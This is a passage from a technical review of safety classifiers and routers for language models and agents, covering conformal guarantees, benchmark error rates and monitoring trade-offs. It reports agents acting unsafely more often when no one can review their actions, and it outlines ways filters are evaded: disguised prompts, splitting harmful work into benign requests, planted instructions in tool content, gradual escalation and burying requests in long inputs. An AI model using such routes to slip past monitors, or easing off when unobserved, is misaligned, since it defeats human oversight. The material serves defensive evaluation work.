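Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, applied this to a router that saves money by sending queries to Mixtral-8x7B instead of GPT-4. They call a query unsafe to route if Mixtral gets it wrong and GPT-4 gets it right, so "safety" here has nothing to do with harm. The procedure has four steps:

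1. Convert each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and train a simple classifier to score how safe it is to route.
2. For each possible threshold *t*, count the calibration queries that score at least *t*, called *n*, and the number of those that are unsafe, called *k*.
3. Calculate the Clopper-Pearson upper bound, which is the highest true failure rate that would still give *k* or fewer failures in *n* queries with probability δ.
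4. Use the lowest threshold whose bound is no greater than the permitted failure rate, α.

The method in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) is meant to guarantee that the true failure rate among routed queries exceeds a limit, α, with probability at most δ, which the paper sets at 10%. If none of *n* routed queries fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − δ^(1/*n*). For example, 300 routed queries with no failures support a bound of 0.76%.

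Uddin and Bauer compared their router with one whose threshold they had simply tuned on separate data.

| Benchmark | Permitted failures | Router | Queries sent to Mixtral | Failures among them | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 30% | Conformal | 36.7% | 28.0% | 35% |
| | | Tuned | 59.6% | 31.7% | 58% |
| MMLU, 57 subjects | 20% | Conformal | 90.3% | 19.1% | 87% |
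| | | Tuned | 92.6% | 19.6% | 90% |

The conformal router stayed within the limit on both benchmarks, while the tuned router exceeded it on mathematics. The guarantee doesn't make the classifier better at telling safe queries from unsafe ones. On mathematics, a safe query scored higher than an unsafe one only 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the router had to keep most queries away from Mixtral.

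These results come from one random split of the data and one pair of old models. The threshold search also weakens the guarantee. The standard approach starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it until it fails, but this router starts with the loosest and stops at the first that passes. Each threshold it tries is therefore another chance to pass by luck. Uddin and colleagues argue that no correction is needed. Uddin and Bauer rely instead on failures falling steadily as the threshold rises, which held for more than 99% of steps in their data. That makes a lucky pass less likely but doesn't rule it out.

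*RACER* (2026), another conformal router, bounds the expected error averaged over possible calibration sets, so a particular deployment could exceed the target more often than Uddin and Bauer's method is meant to allow.

When the method is applied to rare harms, the useful guarantee is about recall, the share of restricted requests that the router catches. A guarantee that at most 1% of normally answered requests are restricted is worthless if only 1 request in 10,000 is restricted, because a service with no router would meet it. To show with 90% confidence that a router misses at most 1% of restricted requests, a developer would need to test it on 230 restricted examples and find no misses. Finding that many in real traffic would mean labelling about 2.3 million requests. Developers can write synthetic examples instead, but the guarantee then covers only requests like the synthetic ones.

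### Why the guarantee lapses

All of these guarantees assume that calibration data and new requests are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern. A new product feature, a news event or a different group of customers can break that assumption. An agent's work can also break it, because each step depends on the one before. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which describes a router for individual agent steps, notes that the router's calibration doesn't bound the chance of misrouting, and that a conformal guarantee would need exchangeability across steps.

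Attackers deliberately break the assumption that future requests will resemble the calibration set. Suppose 90% of the restricted requests in that set are plainly worded and the router misses 0.5% of them, while the other 10% are disguised and it misses 5.5% of those. The overall miss rate is 1%. If every attacker then uses a disguise, the miss rate rises to 5.5% even though the router hasn't changed, and attackers who search for the best disguise will push it higher.

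*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) measured such a drop in a safety classifier trained only on plainly worded prompts. The classifier was 78.5% accurate on prompts of that kind and 59.1% accurate on versions rewritten to evade safeguards. Prompt length alone can have a similar effect. One of Kramár and colleagues' simpler probes, trained on short prompts, missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts.

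Some methods keep adjusting during use. The conformal monitor in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* stayed within its theoretical bound on the rewritten prompts, though at a higher cost. Other methods give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic, which works only if the change is visible in the inputs. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) constructs an attack that leaves the inputs unchanged, so this reweighting can't correct for it.

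### Identical text from different users

Some errors would remain even with unlimited data and a perfect reading of the text. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone who wants to make a virus harder for the immune system to detect.

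Suppose 1,000 people send exactly that question and one of them means harm. A router that has only the text must apply the same rule to all of them. Flagging the question affects 999 honest people, while answering it helps the one attacker. Flagging at random half the time affects about 500 honest people and still gives the attacker an even chance of getting an answer. Earlier messages help distinguish the attacker only if they are truthful, and Wybitul points out that an attacker can invent them.

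Defining the restricted class by content, as Anthropic does for dual-use virology, makes all 1,000 flags correct but doesn't help the 999 honest people. Only information from outside the text, such as a verified identity, can distinguish them from the attacker.

### Harmless parts and the theory of filtering

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied filters that classify a model's output by its meaning. Their main proof assumes that a model can apply any reversible code to its answer, and that the user may know how to decode it. If the filter forbids even one text, any other text could be a coded version of it. A filter that must block forbidden meaning however it is written would then have to block every text, so it can only permit everything or nothing.

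This is a worst-case standard for filters that judge the output alone. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't apply to systems that check the prompt and output together, and that they didn't consider methods that use a model's internal activations. Fable 5's router checks the prompt and output together and also uses internal activations. Models also make mistakes when following complicated encoding instructions. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks that disguised both the request and the answer cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%, though a stronger model might lose less.

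Decomposition is harder to rule out. Ransomware, for example, consists of functions that have ordinary uses, such as encrypting files. An attacker can request each function in a separate conversation and assemble them afterwards. No single request or answer is harmful, so a filter that judges each conversation alone won't detect the attack. But the attacker must know which parts to request and how they fit together, which requires some of the expertise that the filter is meant to withhold.

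Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much an attacker learns from such answers. If the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question rises from *p*(before) to *p*(after), the leakage is

*p*(after) × ln[*p*(after) / *p*(before)]

Going from 25% to 90% confidence gives a leakage of 1.15. If each answer leaks at most ε on average, *k* answers leak at most *k*ε, plus a term for any dependence between the answers, so a limit that looks strict for one question can allow a large total leakage over a hundred.

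Glukhov and colleagues also describe a defence that keeps leakage within a chosen limit by returning the real answer only some of the time and nothing otherwise. Suppose a provider wants total leakage of at most 0.1 over 100 independent questions, or 0.001 per question. If the most revealing answer would leak 0.5, the provider can return a real answer only 0.2% of the time, so honest users would also get an answer to only one question in 500.

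That calculation assumes the provider knows what attackers already believe, how many questions they will ask and how much the worst answer would reveal. No provider knows these things very precisely. More generally, a defence of this kind can stay useful only to the extent that honest users and attackers want to learn different things, and in virology and cybersecurity their interests often overlap.

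Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove another limit under a standard cryptographic assumption. A harmful instruction can be locked inside a puzzle that takes a long time to solve. A model with enough computing time can solve it and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one. The proof shows that such models can exist. Ball and colleagues concede that their examples are contrived but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. The theorem covers filters outside the model, so it doesn't rule out detection by a probe that reads the model's activations as it solves the puzzle.

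### The value of cost and delay

A router may still be useful despite these proofs, because a safeguard that someone can eventually beat may stop people with less time or skill. Glukhov and colleagues accepted in 2023 that classifiers can make attacks harder, and recommended treating the problem as one of computer security, using access controls and monitoring as well as filters.

Getting past a classifier can take considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to look for universal jailbreaks, single methods that unlock answers to a whole set of restricted questions. Against the first-generation classifiers, participants found four that worked on every question, after an average of 27 hours each. Against the exchange classifier they found one, which took 100 hours. They found none in about 1,700 hours of attempts against the final system. One may still exist, since experts working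 outside the paid programme broke the earlier two-stage cascade with substantial effort and automated tools.

Failed attempts also leave evidence. At 99% recall, an attacker making independent attempts would set off an average of 99 flags before the first success. An honest user with a 0.5% false-alarm rate would average about half a flag over 100 requests. A developer who counts flags by account can separate the two much more reliably than by looking at any single flag. The virologist who gets a false alarm on a tenth of her requests is harder to tell apart from an attacker, so a person still needs to review accounts with many flags. Delay also stops helping once someone publishes a working method, since others can copy it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it.

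## Tests on labelled requests

The arithmetic so far has mostly used invented error rates. To measure real ones, a tester takes requests that someone has already sorted into classes, runs the router on them and counts the disagreements. The result depends on the router, but also on which requests the tester picks and who sorted them.

### When a block counts as a mistake

A block that frustrates an honest user may still be what the developer intended. Anthropic has listed what Fable 5's classifiers should do with each of four tiers of cybersecurity requests.

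| Tier | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, tampering with logs to hide a break-in | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a client's defences by attacking them | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
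| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

By this list, blocking the exploit for the refund page is correct, even if the user only wants to convince a colleague. Blocking a scan of the company's public servers is a drawback that Anthropic chose to accept, and blocking the refund code would be a false alarm. All three blocks look the same to the user, who gets the weaker model, but a better classifier would fix only the false alarm. Allowing the exploit or the scan would require a different policy or a way to check who is asking.

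The boundary of one restricted class also changes over time. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, while letting it find the ones they can. Whether a request is restricted therefore depends on how good those models are at the time, and a label that was correct in June could be wrong by December.

### Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1

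Anthropic tested the cyber classifiers on Fable 5.1, its September 2026 model, in three ways. The first used harmful requests from the prohibited and high-risk tiers. The classifiers saturated this test, meaning they reached the top of its scale, so it could not show further improvement.

The second test covered searches for vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 allows users to search source code, because people with access to the original program are more often defenders. It blocks searches of compiled binaries, the form in which most commercial software ships, because the people doing them are more often attackers, although Anthropic concedes that some of these searches are innocent. In the test, Fable 5.1 blocked source code searches less often than Fable 5 did and about as rarely as Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 5's safeguards let through some of the forbidden work on binaries.

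The third test used purely defensive coding requests, such as patching a known flaw or responding to a break-in. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 did.

The improvement on source code comes mainly from a change of policy, since Anthropic decided to permit that work. The improvement on defensive coding is better evidence that the classifier sorts more accurately, because Anthropic had already meant to allow that work. But a looser threshold could also have produced it, and a saturated test of harmful requests is a poor way to check whether the classifier now misses more of them.

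For the defensive test, Anthropic took cyber-related sessions with two earlier models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model decide which were purely defensive. Using real sessions is a strength, because the false alarms are ones that working programmers would meet. The vulnerability requests also came from real traffic, and a language model graded them, but Anthropic's monitoring probes had selected them first, so the sample excludes any request the probes missed. Fable's router also starts with a probe, so the sample may leave out the requests the router is most likely to miss.

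### An outside test with exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes an outside test from June 2026, the month Fable 5 launched. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The tester sent each question to Fable 5 in a separate session, with an instruction to reply with only a letter, and gave Opus 4.8 the same questions as a control.

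| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%, and Opus 4.8 answered all of them. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Another asked which of taste, hearing and smell depend on detecting chemicals.

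The 36% figure mostly reflects the choice of subjects, since a test with more philosophy and less biology would have produced a lower figure. The rates for single subjects are more informative, but each comes from only 15 questions, so the true rate could have been as low as about 78% for high-school biology and as high as about 22% for computer security. The tester emphasises that Fable 5 blocked school biology more often than virology, but the difference was only four questions. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

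The rates are also out of date, because Anthropic retuned the classifier in August. The tester had warned that Anthropic could do this at any time.

Most of the biology blocks that the tester calls a misfire followed from Anthropic's deliberately broad launch policy. The test shows how broad that policy was in practice, since it caught questions that a 15-year-old might get for homework. Anyone running several agents at once could lose more than one answer to a block. In Claude Code, a block appeared as an error, and the tester notes that a single such error can stop the whole job.

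The zero for computer security is consistent with Anthropic's tiers, in which education is benign, but it is weak evidence about practical work. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new cyber classifier, it acknowledged that the classifier would flag more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic found that its September model rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics. It ran that test on Mythos 5.1, the form of the model without Fable's extra safeguards, so the result describes how often the model itself refuses. The outside test used exam questions to test a model and its classifiers together. The two results don't contradict each other, because a classifier can block benign questions that the model would answer.

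### Execute, ask or refuse

A guard that checks an agent's actions often needs a third option besides allowing and blocking, because many actions are fine if the user wants them and harmful otherwise. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to review each proposed action and choose whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse.

Much of their data came from agents working in real office applications, including a password manager and a health records system, on private servers filled with made-up content. Two language models labelled every step. The researchers settled the disagreements and checked all 1,436 test examples, reporting 92% human agreement. They then compared their guard with general models given only written instructions.

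| Guard | Overall accuracy | Harmful actions refused | Safe actions it asked about | Actions it executed but should have asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 92.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 82.1% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 52.0% | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 61.0% | 3.7% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Safety Sentry before training) | 52.0% | 56.1% | 23.0% | 47.0% |

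DeepSeek-V3 interrupted users least often, but only because it rarely asked about anything. It executed more than half of the actions it should have asked about first.

The comparison favours Safety Sentry because it was trained on thousands of examples labelled in the same way as the test. Chen and colleagues also tested it on an email application excluded from the training data. Its accuracy fell to 85.4%, and it asked about 16.5% of safe actions, three times the previous rate. Its lead over Opus 4.7 shrank from 18 points to less than 5. It still refused 93.5% of harmful actions, so the change of application mostly affected its decisions about when to ask.

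The guard gives a probability to each of its three options. If refusal is the most probable, it refuses. Otherwise it calculates

*q* = *p*(execute) / (*p*(execute) + *p*(ask))

and executes the action if *q* is at least a threshold, τ. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for executing, 0.3 for asking and 0.1 for refusing, so that *q* is 0.67. For the password manager, the threshold that gave the lowest total of the two asking errors was 0.78, and the guard would ask. For a customer-support ticketing system it was 0.38, and the guard would go ahead. An operator can move this threshold without retraining the guard, and doing so never turns a refusal into permission.

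Some test examples came in pairs that were identical except for a note about the user's preferences, which changed the right answer. For example, a cautious user might want to confirm every permanent change, while another might have already approved routine ones. Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% without the notes to 56.5% with them, and GPT-5.5's fell from 69.6% to 52.2%. Guessing would score 33%. Safety Sentry lost only 1.4 points, so a guard can learn to use this kind of context if its training includes it.

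*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests the same problem by placing each of 40 scenarios in four authorization contexts, which gives 160 inputs. One guard, PolicyGuard, returned no valid label for 67 of them. It reached its limit of four output tokens on every input, and sometimes that was too few to complete a label. In a real product, the developer's default would determine whether an action goes ahead when the guard returns no valid label. If the default allows it, a risky action would go ahead because of a formatting fault.

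### Guards that stop the work as well as the attack

In the AgentDojo benchmark, an agent does ordinary tasks with tools while attackers plant instructions in the material it reads. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) used it in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* to compare several guards on an agent running GPT-4o, and published what they call false positive and false negative rates.

Those names are misleading. Every figure in the "false positive rate" column equals 100% minus the share of user tasks completed, so it includes tasks that the agent would have failed anyway. Even the agent with no guard, which cannot raise a false alarm, has a rate of 43%. The "false negative rate" is the share of attacks that succeeded. The table uses plainer names and adds the change from the unguarded agent, in percentage points.

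| Guard | User tasks not completed | Change from no guard | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | | 47.5% |
| TAS | 36.7% | −6.6 | 3.9% |
| Progent | 37.3% | −6.0 | 46.5% |
| Firewalls | 47.2% | +3.9 | 12.7% |
| GuardAgent | 65.1% | +21.8 | 5.0% |
| DRIFT | 69.4% | +26.1 | 15.8% |
| AgentSentinel | 89.8% | +46.5 | 5.0% |

AgentSentinel and GuardAgent stopped about the same share of attacks, but with AgentSentinel the agent could finish only one task in ten. Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may call, left the agent free to work but stopped almost no attacks in this set-up.

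TAS did best on both measures, but it is Pan and colleagues' own method, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. TAS sets a single risk budget for the whole job instead of judging each step alone. Before a step, it samples 200 possible outcomes and scores the danger of each. It then averages the worst 5%, giving the most weight to the very worst, and rejects the step if the result exceeds the remaining budget. Early risks therefore leave less of the budget for later steps. Pan and colleagues found that TAS took 2.3 times as much computation as running with no defence.

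The value of a guard also depends on the model it protects. With the newer GPT-5.2 and no guard, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded. AgentSentinel reduced that to 4.4%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 77% to 15%. A developer who chose a guard based on the GPT-4o results could lose many completed tasks to block attacks that would mostly fail against a newer model anyway.

### Claude Code's auto mode

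Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, has more published error rates than most products. Fixed rules apply first and let the agent read files and edit the project it is working on without a classifier check. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to a fast filter that is biased towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, a slower stage reasons about it and makes the final decision.

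Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error counted | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses, which is the usual trade-off in a cascade. Both sets of real actions have weaknesses. There were only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found those actions because an employee had refused them or someone flagged them afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

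In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It found words that resembled approval and didn't check whether they covered the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) probably isn't asking the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but none of the rewrites was a net improvement.

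The refund change would run into this weakness. The agent could edit the code with no classifier check, because the file is inside the project and the user can restore the old version. Deploying the change would require a check, because the classifier's default rules block deployments to live systems unless the user has authorised them. The user did ask for the deployment, but the classifier would have to decide whether that request covers everything the agent now proposes, such as skipping a failed safety check. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes like this themselves.

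False alarms do less damage here than in a router that switches models, because the agent receives the reason for a block and usually finds another way to do the job. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that submits 500 actions to the check has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming independent errors. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person.

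Later tests of auto mode produced quite different miss rates. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions for Anthropic. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, so the improvement was not limited to the examples the classifier was shown.

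besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much harsher result second-hand. In the experiment it describes, the agent received deliberately ambiguous tasks, with permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. Auto mode stopped 27 of the 142 actions that went beyond what was permitted.

| Dangerous actions | Missed by auto mode |
|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
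| Apollo Research's attacks, after the improvements | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands, also shown to paid testers | 11% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |

The tests used different versions of the classifier, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The order still makes sense, since auto mode does well when an action is dangerous whoever asked for it and badly when the answer depends on what the user meant. Part of the 81% comes from edits that the fixed rules let through without sending them to the classifier. Among the actions that did reach the classifier, it still missed 70% of those it should have blocked. It also raised false alarms on 20% of the permitted actions in that experiment, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's ordinary traffic.

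Anthropic also studied real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than a controlled test because users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a language model graded the harm. Still, it suggests that a classifier with a substantial miss rate can improve on manual approval in practice.

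### Whether the agent notices the risk itself

A separate guard would matter less if agents reliably noticed risk and stopped on their own. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models for this in *AURA-Eval*. They used 157 records of agents that ran into trouble during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. They cut each record off at a risky decision and asked a model for its next thought and action.

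They then changed one detail at a time. In one record, a user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight while a video editor is running. In the altered version, the computer is running an intensive-care monitor. Where they could, they also wrote matching versions of a scenario, one in which the agent could safely do what the user asked and one in which it couldn't.

| Models | Unsafe actions when a safe way existed | Unsafe actions when none existed |
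|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 5–7% | 27–40% |
| Other open-weight models | 12–22% | 58–83% |

Frontier models rarely refused when there was a safe way to proceed, so they weren't staying safe through needless refusals. Their difficulty was recognising when they shouldn't go ahead. Across the models, an unsafe action most often followed a thought that didn't mention the risk. Noticing the risk helped, but Llama-3.1-8B still acted unsafely about half the time after writing out what could go wrong.

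Removing oversight had the largest effect of the changes that Shang and colleagues describe in detail. They took 86 cases in which a model had acted safely and altered them so that nobody could review the action before it took effect. The model then acted unsafely in 45 of them, or 52%. Raising the number of people or things affected changed the model's behaviour in only 14 of 78 cases. In one example, models that had held back customers' personal data sent it once the user had approved the sharing in advance and gone offline. An agent working alone for hours is in much the same position, so it may be less cautious than it would be under supervision.

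The test covers only one decision, and an agent might catch its mistake a step later. Of the models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest overall rate of unsafe actions, at 16.9%, and newer models may do better. But in the hardest cases, the rate of unsafe actions was 27% or more, so an agent's own judgement is a poor substitute for a separate check.

### Sorting by subject instead of safety

A router that a company uses to save money may send dangerous requests to the model less able to refuse them, as the one that sent almost every harmful prompt to Mistral-7B did. Kassem and colleagues tested four other routers on the same benchmark, DSC. The table shows how often each router chose the stronger of its two models.

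| Router | Harmful prompts | Simple arithmetic | Simple code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| BERT classifier | 8% | 98% | 100% |
| Language-model classifier | 48% | 100% | 92% |
| Amazon's router for Claude models | 10% | 64% | 30% |
| Amazon's router for Llama models | 69% | 70% | 32% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 57% |

On harmful prompts, three of the five routers did much worse than random choice, and a fourth did about as well as random choice. The fifth, Amazon's router for Llama models, did better, sending 69% of harmful prompts to its stronger model. But it also sent 70% of simple sums and 75% of writing tasks there, so there is no evidence that it recognised harm.

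This behaviour probably came from the training data. The three open-source routers were trained on people's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. Kassem and colleagues examined 48 harmful prompts that one of these routers had sent to the weaker model, and found that 45 closely resembled examples in that data. The pattern matters more than the exact percentages because the harmful set contained only 50 prompts.

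### What a fixed set of labels leaves out

People disagree about how to label agents' actions, as they do about harmful messages. In Shang and colleagues' validation, human annotators agreed 89% of the time on whether an action was safe. Panels of language models matched the human verdict 79% of the time, and 97% of the time when all the models on the panel agreed. The disagreements are therefore concentrated in the difficult cases, where a router most needs testing. If one guard leads another by a few points on such a test, its verdicts may only be closer to the labellers' opinions. When language models write the labels, a guard built on a similar model can also make the same mistakes they do, and the test then scores those mistakes as correct.

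Test sets can differ on whether advance consent is enough. In Chen and colleagues' data, executing an action is correct when the user has approved that kind of routine work in advance, but in the customer-data example from AURA-Eval, going ahead on advance approval is unsafe. Both labels are reasonable because sharing personal data outside a company is far more serious than a routine edit. But a guard that learned only from Chen and colleagues' data could treat advance approval as enough for serious actions too, and so get the AURA-Eval example wrong.

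The mix of cases in the test set is another problem. In Safety Sentry's test set, 34% of actions called for a question and 28% for a refusal, so most of the guard's questions were justified. If only 1 action in 100 needed a question in real work and the rest were safe, a guard with the same error rates would ask about nearly 5 safe actions for every action that needed a question. At least five of every six questions would then be unnecessary.

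A saturated test, one on which classifiers get perfect scores, can't distinguish a classifier that barely passes from one that passes easily. If Anthropic loosened a threshold to avoid blocking defensive programmers, the classifier might keep its perfect score on the harmful-request test until it had become much worse at catching harmful requests. A harder test can detect smaller differences, as Anthropic's set of binary searches did when Sonnet 5's safeguards failed part of it.

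## Tests on conversations that change course

Suppose the agent working on the refund code reports that a safety check has failed and asks whether to skip it and deploy the change. The user replies "yes". A few minutes earlier, the user may have typed the same word when the agent offered to scale the soup recipe up to serve six. A router that judges only the latest message has to treat both replies alike, because only the earlier turns show that one of them approves something risky.

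The topic or risk of a real conversation can change partway through, which is called topic drift. The user may have moved on to something else, or may be deliberately working towards a harmful request. Many tests on labelled requests avoid this problem because each example contains everything needed to judge it.

### How much of the conversation to include

Developers have four main options, and each invites its own kind of error.

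| What the router judges | Typical error |
|---|---|
| The latest message alone | A "yes" that approves something dangerous goes through |
| A window of recent messages | Anything before the window, or trimmed from it, has no effect |
| The whole history | A harmless question gets flagged because of an old topic |
| A running risk score | The score fades before the harm arrives, or stays high after the danger has passed |

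LiteLLM makes software that companies use to send requests to different AI models. *Auto Router v1.97*, by LiteLLM engineer Lo, measures how much context a router needs. This router sorts requests into four tiers by difficulty rather than risk, but short replies cause the same problem. "Yes, go ahead" looks like an easy request even if it approves the redesign of a whole software component.

Lo ran 5,600 classifier calls on three sets of conversations, using GPT-5.4 mini, a small language model, as the classifier. Lo varied only the number of earlier messages in the input and whether they included the assistant's replies. The table gives the share of calls in which the model's tier matched the reference label when the input included the assistant's replies.

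| Earlier messages included | Short replies | MT-Bench (two-part test questions) | ShareGPT (real chatbot conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.4% | 83.8% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 53.1% | 84.4% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 53.1% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 85.0% | 55.0% | 91.9% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 55.6% | 88.8% |

For the short replies that made sense only with the history, agreement was 14% with no earlier messages, 47% with one and 78% with two, and it stayed flat after that. Lo thinks the result with one message was weak because one message shows that there is a conversation but not what it is about. These percentages are approximate because they come from only 36 calls, apparently 18 conversations run twice. Even with the extra context, the classifier never cost more than 61 cents per 1,000 requests, and Lo found no measurable delay.

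Without conversation history, the classifier mostly erred by choosing too cheap a tier. It put 66% of the short-reply calls in the cheapest tier, compared with 30% when it had two earlier messages. A similar error in risk routing would give the lightest oversight to short replies that approve consequential work.

Lo points out that the labels favour the use of context, because they give a short reply the same difficulty as the work it approves. That makes sense for "yes", but a test built on this rule can't show whether the router drops an old topic when the user moves on. Agreement on the ShareGPT conversations fell from 91.9% with three earlier messages to 88.8% with ten. Old topics might have interfered, but the drop amounts to about five calls and could easily be chance.

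A window can also leave out text the router needs. By default, LiteLLM's router cuts each earlier message to 200 characters and omits tool output and the assistant's replies. This does little harm for judging difficulty, where Lo found that two or three of the user's own messages were enough, but it could be a serious gap for judging risk. In the refund conversation, the user's messages contain an ordinary request to deploy some code and then a "yes". The proposal to skip the safety check is in the agent's message, so the router would approve it without having it in its input.

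LiteLLM describes an option in the same product that runs the classifier only when the user makes a new request. The decision then applies to the tool results, follow-ups and retries that come after it. This saves money, and a task's difficulty probably doesn't change much from one tool result to the next, but its risk can. A web page that the agent opens at step 20 may contain planted instructions, and a decision from step 1 was made without checking them. Fable's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so they have a chance of catching this.

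### When an old topic decides a new question

Giving the router the whole history avoids these gaps but creates a different problem. In *fix*, a code change to another router, the developer evansantos (2026) describes a classifier that received entire conversations, one of them more than 235 messages and 300,000 characters long. It sent every request in that conversation to the most powerful tier, even one that said only "oi" (Portuguese for "hi"), because the length of the history triggered a signal for lengthy content. After the change, the classifier received only the system prompt, the last three messages and the current one, which is close to the window that Lo settled on.

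This was one person's project, and the router again sorted by difficulty. But a risk router that judges the whole history can fail in the same way, since a long enough conversation will usually contain something that looks risky. Fable's users can run into this. Suppose a user asks for the exploit against the refund page, gets an answer from Opus, then switches back to Fable and asks how long to cook lentils. Anthropic warns that the safeguards may cause another fallback if the original request is still in the conversation. Editing the earlier message often helps.

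Whether this counts as a false alarm depends on whether the router is supposed to judge the latest message or the whole conversation. The lentil question is harmless, but the conversation contains a restricted request. A router that judged only the latest message would have nothing to flag if a blocked user asked about lentils and then typed "now continue with what we were doing". But if the router judges the whole conversation, an honest user gets the weaker model for the lentils and for everything else until the old request is gone.

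### One bad request in a very long input

Even a classifier that receives the whole input may miss the part that matters. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with their cyberattack probes. They padded short requests, some harmful and some harmless, with software code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful prompts, the request was at the start, at the end, or just before the last block of code.

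They also wrote conversations that change course. Some begin innocently and escalate over several turns until they are clearly malicious. Others discuss security in much the same way but never become malicious. The table compares some of the probes with two Gemini models prompted to act as judges.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Harmless very long prompts flagged | Gradual attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
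|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Highest-score probe | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| Probe the researchers selected | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% | 27.4% | 14.8% |

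The attention probe, which was trained only on short prompts, caught nine in ten short attacks but missed nearly nine in ten long ones. The probe scores every token and takes a weighted average, with more weight on tokens that seem relevant, so a long prompt can dilute the score of a harmful request. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens and each gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary token. Among 1,000 ordinary tokens, the request accounts for 75% of the total weight. Among 900,000, it accounts for 0.3%, and the average almost entirely reflects the surrounding code.

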